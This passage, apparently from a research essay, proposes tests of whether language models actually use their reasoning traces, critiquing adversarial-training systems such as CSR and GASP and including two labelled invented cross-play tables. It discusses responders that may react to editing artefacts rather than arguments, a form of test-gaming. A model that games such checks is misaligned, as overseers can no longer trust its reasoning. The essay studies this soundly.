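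Some of the wording edits also assert a wrong option or rule out the right one. On MMLU's "global facts" questions, where reasoning helps little, Gemma followed 53.7% of errors. It may simply have repeated a stated answer when it couldn't produce the right one itself. The link with difficulty was weaker in a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model, which followed only 16.8% of errors on BBH despite solving 20.2% of the questions unaided.

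The effect of an error also depends on model size. Aravindan and Kejriwal found that a wrong calculation lowered accuracy by 56 to 58 points in two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, by 7 points in GPT-5.2, and not at all in Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. A test therefore has to compare a trained responder with its untrained version on the same problems.

Before GASP training, Qwen3-4B recovered from only 13.8% of corruptions on GSM8K problems that it could reliably solve, which looks strange given that Gemma and Llama recovered from most errors on that dataset. GASP's corruptions are longer and GPT-5 wrote them to mislead, which could explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens in training. If their tests had the same limit, some of the early failures may have been unfinished answers, and some of the improvement may have come from the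 model learning to finish sooner.

### Edits held out of training

The first test trains the responder on some kinds of edit and measures it on others. Suppose training used the conspicuous edit in the pen-shop problem (3 × 6 = 16) and the test uses the clean one (3 × 5 = 15), which changes the implied answer from 14 to 11. If training rewarded changed answers, a responder that follows its trace outputs 11, while one that reacts only to false equations outputs 14. If training rewarded recovery, a responder that checks its trace outputs 14, while one that has learnt to fix only false equations outputs 11.

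The weakness is that edits can look different and still share an artefact, as CSR's held-out edits may have done. Transfer can also be inconsistent, as Hase and Potts found with cues against an option.

Untrained models handle some edits much better than others. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's tests, GPT-4o-mini lost 25 points after a wrong calculation and 20 after a change of units, but gained 2 after a false claim attributed to the problem's author. A good score on a new kind of edit may only mean the edit was easy, so the test should also score the untrained model on each kind.

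### Sham edits

A sham edit changes the text but not the argument. The tester might paraphrase a step, add an irrelevant fact or alter a number that no later step uses. A responder whose answers depend on the argument should keep its answer, while one that reacts to editing should change it about as often as it does after a real corruption.

Sham edits have to resemble the real ones, or the responder can tell them apart by style. Ye and colleagues accept a corruption only if it changes the length by at most two tokens and doesn't make the text much less predictable, but they exempt their paraphrases from these checks. The comparison would be fairer if the paraphrases had to pass them too.

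Aravindan and Kejriwal tested two kinds of edit that were meant to leave the mathematics valid. Adding redundant remarks lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 points, but in the published example, the remarks mention that the person is 19 and that 19 is her favourite number. The answer is also 19, so a model could copy it from the remarks. Changing the units, for instance from 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds, lowered average accuracy by 8.6 points. The researchers point out that many of the questions don't specify a unit, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been right.

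A responder that only looks for false equations can pass a paraphrase test, so testers also need a false equation that doesn't affect the answer. In the pen-shop problem, the tester could add "The boxes cost 2 dollars each, so all 3 cost 7" without changing the count of pens. A responder that follows the relevant steps will still answer 14, but one that reacts to any false equation will change its answer.

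CSR has mixed results here. On HotpotQA, Akter and colleagues report that 89.5% of changed answers followed a meaningful edit, up from 41.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. That share depends on how many harmless edits the test contains. Elsewhere they report that the answer changed after 92.1% of edits to names that mattered and 51.7% of edits to names that didn't. In a test with equal numbers of each, only 64% of the changed answers would follow an edit that mattered.

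GASP's nearest equivalent test rewords the question instead of the trace. DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, began with 25.6% accuracy on reworded versions of GSM8K questions it could reliably solve, but 39.2% on the full set. These figures are hard to believe because they imply that the model did better on the questions it found harder.

### A fresh adversary

The third test freezes the responder and trains a new generator against it from scratch, with the same reward and validity check. If the responder has learnt to handle only the original generator's kinds of perturbation, the new generator should soon beat it far more often than the original did. If it has learnt something general, the two generators should do about equally well. Elazar and Goldberg's experiments showed that a good result against the original generator can't replace this test.

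A new generator may also fail because its training failed, for instance if no attack succeeds and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Testers can guard against this by training the generator with several random seeds, starting it from examples of successful attacks, and confirming that it can beat the untrained responder.

A responder that solves every problem from the question would defeat any number of new generators without reading the trace, which limits what the test can show about GASP. It would still be a much harder test than GASP has faced, because GPT-5 wrote the existing test corruptions without learning from the responder's mistakes. A simpler intermediate step would be to have GPT-5 write 64 corruptions of each trace and keep the most damaging one. The trained Qwen3-4B failed on 1.8% of single corruptions. If those failures fell at random, at least one of the 64 would cause a failure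 on about 69% of problems. The real figure would probably be lower, because failures tend to cluster on particular problems, but an average success rate of 98.2% on single corruptions doesn't rule out a serious weakness.

### Every generator against every responder

Developers can get more from a finished run by saving both models after each round and playing every saved generator against every saved responder. Here is an invented run that makes steady progress. The cells give the share of games that the responder wins:

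| | Responder 1 | Responder 2 | Responder 3 | Responder 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 60% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Generator 2 | 45% | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Generator 3 | 35% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Generator 4 | 30% | 35% | 45% | 60% |

In a second invented run, the generator alternates between altering numbers and dropping conditions, and the responder adapts to whichever trick is current:

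| | Responder 1 | Responder 2 | Responder 3 | Responder 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Generator 2 | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Generator 3 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Generator 4 | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |

During training, each responder plays only the generator from its own round, so the developer sees only the diagonal, which is 60% throughout in both runs. The runs differ in the other cells. Every row rises from left to right in the run that makes progress, while in the cycling run earlier generators start winning again. For example, generator 1 beats responder 2, loses to responder 3 and then beats responder 4. A row that fell once and never recovered would suggest forgetting instead of a cycle.

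Saving versions too far apart can hide a cycle. A developer who kept only rounds 1 and 3 of the second run would see 60% in every cell and miss the cycle. Sampling error can also create false patterns. With 200 games per cell, each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and testing every pairing of 20 saved versions of each model would require 80,000 games.

A table that shows progress doesn't prove that the responder depends on its reasoning. All the opponents come from one run, so a responder that learnt to detect increasingly faint signs of editing would produce the same rising scores. The table mainly shows whether training is making progress and whether the last responder is the best one to keep.

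SPC includes a small part of such a table, in which its first trained generator won far fewer games against the next critic than against the original one. The Critic-Discernment Game has results from two rounds, which are also consistent with progress. But each has only two versions of the critic or prover, so neither could show an old opponent losing and then winning again.

### Correct traces for unsolved problems

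The next test uses problems that the responder fails on its own, however often it tries. The tester gives it a correct partial trace from a stronger model. The trace completes the difficult step but stops before the answer. The responder should often succeed if it uses the trace and keep failing if it ignores it.

The tester then corrupts the difficult step so that it implies a particular wrong answer. A responder that follows the trace should give that answer. Even a responder that checks carefully should rarely recover from the error, because it couldn't do the step unaided. This is the best way to interpret unchanged answers, since the responder probably didn't reach them by solving the problem afresh.

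A problem labeled "unsolved" may still be one the model can solve, since a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails 20 attempts in a row 36% of the time. The responder could also copy a nearly finished result from the trace, so the tester should vary how much work remains. And a trace from another model may be unfamiliar to the responder, which could lower its score even if it would use its own traces well.

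The existing studies mostly leave these problems out. Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had answered correctly, as did Ye and colleagues. GASP uses a stricter filter, which requires four correct attempts out of four, in its main tests as well as in training.

### Whether the answer is settled early

For the last test, researchers can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, to predict the final answer at the end of the question, before the trace begins. They repeat this after each step. If the answer comes from the trace, the probe should do poorly until the steps that determine the answer appear, and editing those steps should change its prediction to match. If the model has already settled on an answer, the probe should predict it early, and the edits should make little difference.

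But a probe finds information that the model may not use. When Ye and colleagues asked Gemma to name the next closing bracket in a sequence, a probe could read the nesting depth from the model's internal state with 82% accuracy, yet the model solved none of the problems. On a logic task, Gemma answered 99% of questions correctly and had an NLDD of −52.5. The researchers conclude that the model had computed its answer beforehand and that the trace interfered. There may be a simpler explanation. Their corruptions turn statements such as "every wumpus is a zumpus" into "no wumpus is a zumpus", and the extra "no" could push the model towards "False", which is the correct answer in the published example.

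Labels can also make a probe's accuracy misleading. Jia and Mu's first probe distinguished bypass, self-correction and error-following with 99.9% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 75.0% when they replaced labels from a keyword rule with the judge's labels, so the probe had mainly learnt the rule's quirks. They then tried to change the model's behaviour by shifting its internal state in the direction the probe had found, which had no effect in 11,556 attempts. But the strongest version, which combined eight directions, changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed an error.

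A more direct experiment would replace the model's internal state at the end of the question and leave the text unchanged. In the pen-shop problem, the researcher could copy in the state from a version with 5 boxes, whose answer is 26, while the trace still contains 3 × 6 = 18. If the model then answered 26, that would mean the early state determined the result. An answer of 14 would be only weak evidence that the model relied on the trace, because it can still read the original question and the copied state may not contain all the information it has.

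### What each system has faced

The learned-generator systems have taken few of these tests. A dash means that there is no known result:

| Test | CSR | GASP | SPC | Critic-Discernment Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of edit | Passed for other one-word edits | Passed for GPT-5's corruptions, in the same format | Mixed: better on ProcessBench, caught fewer errors on DeltaBench | Better at judging single steps |
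| Sham edits | Passed for paraphrases, failed for many harmless edits | – | – | – |
| Fresh adversary | – | – | – | – |
| Cross-play | – | – | Fits progress, one generator against two critics | Fits progress, two rounds |
| Unsolved problems | – | – | – | – |
| Answer settled early | – | – | – | – |

The GASP paper examines internal states, but it measures how far training shifted them on general question sets, which doesn't show when the model settles on an answer. SPC's critic judges steps, so the tests with unsolved problems and early answers would need a different form. The SPC paper tests whether the critic accepts correct steps, but those steps weren't sham edits.

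Among related systems, Seirênes had mixed results on new kinds of edit, and Juneja and colleagues' judge did badly on errors that its generator rarely produced.

For CSR, the most useful next test is to insert a false equation that is irrelevant to the argument, which would show whether the responder reacts to the edit or to the argument. For GASP, it is to use problems that the model can't solve alone, because no result so far rules out that the model recovers by starting again from the question.
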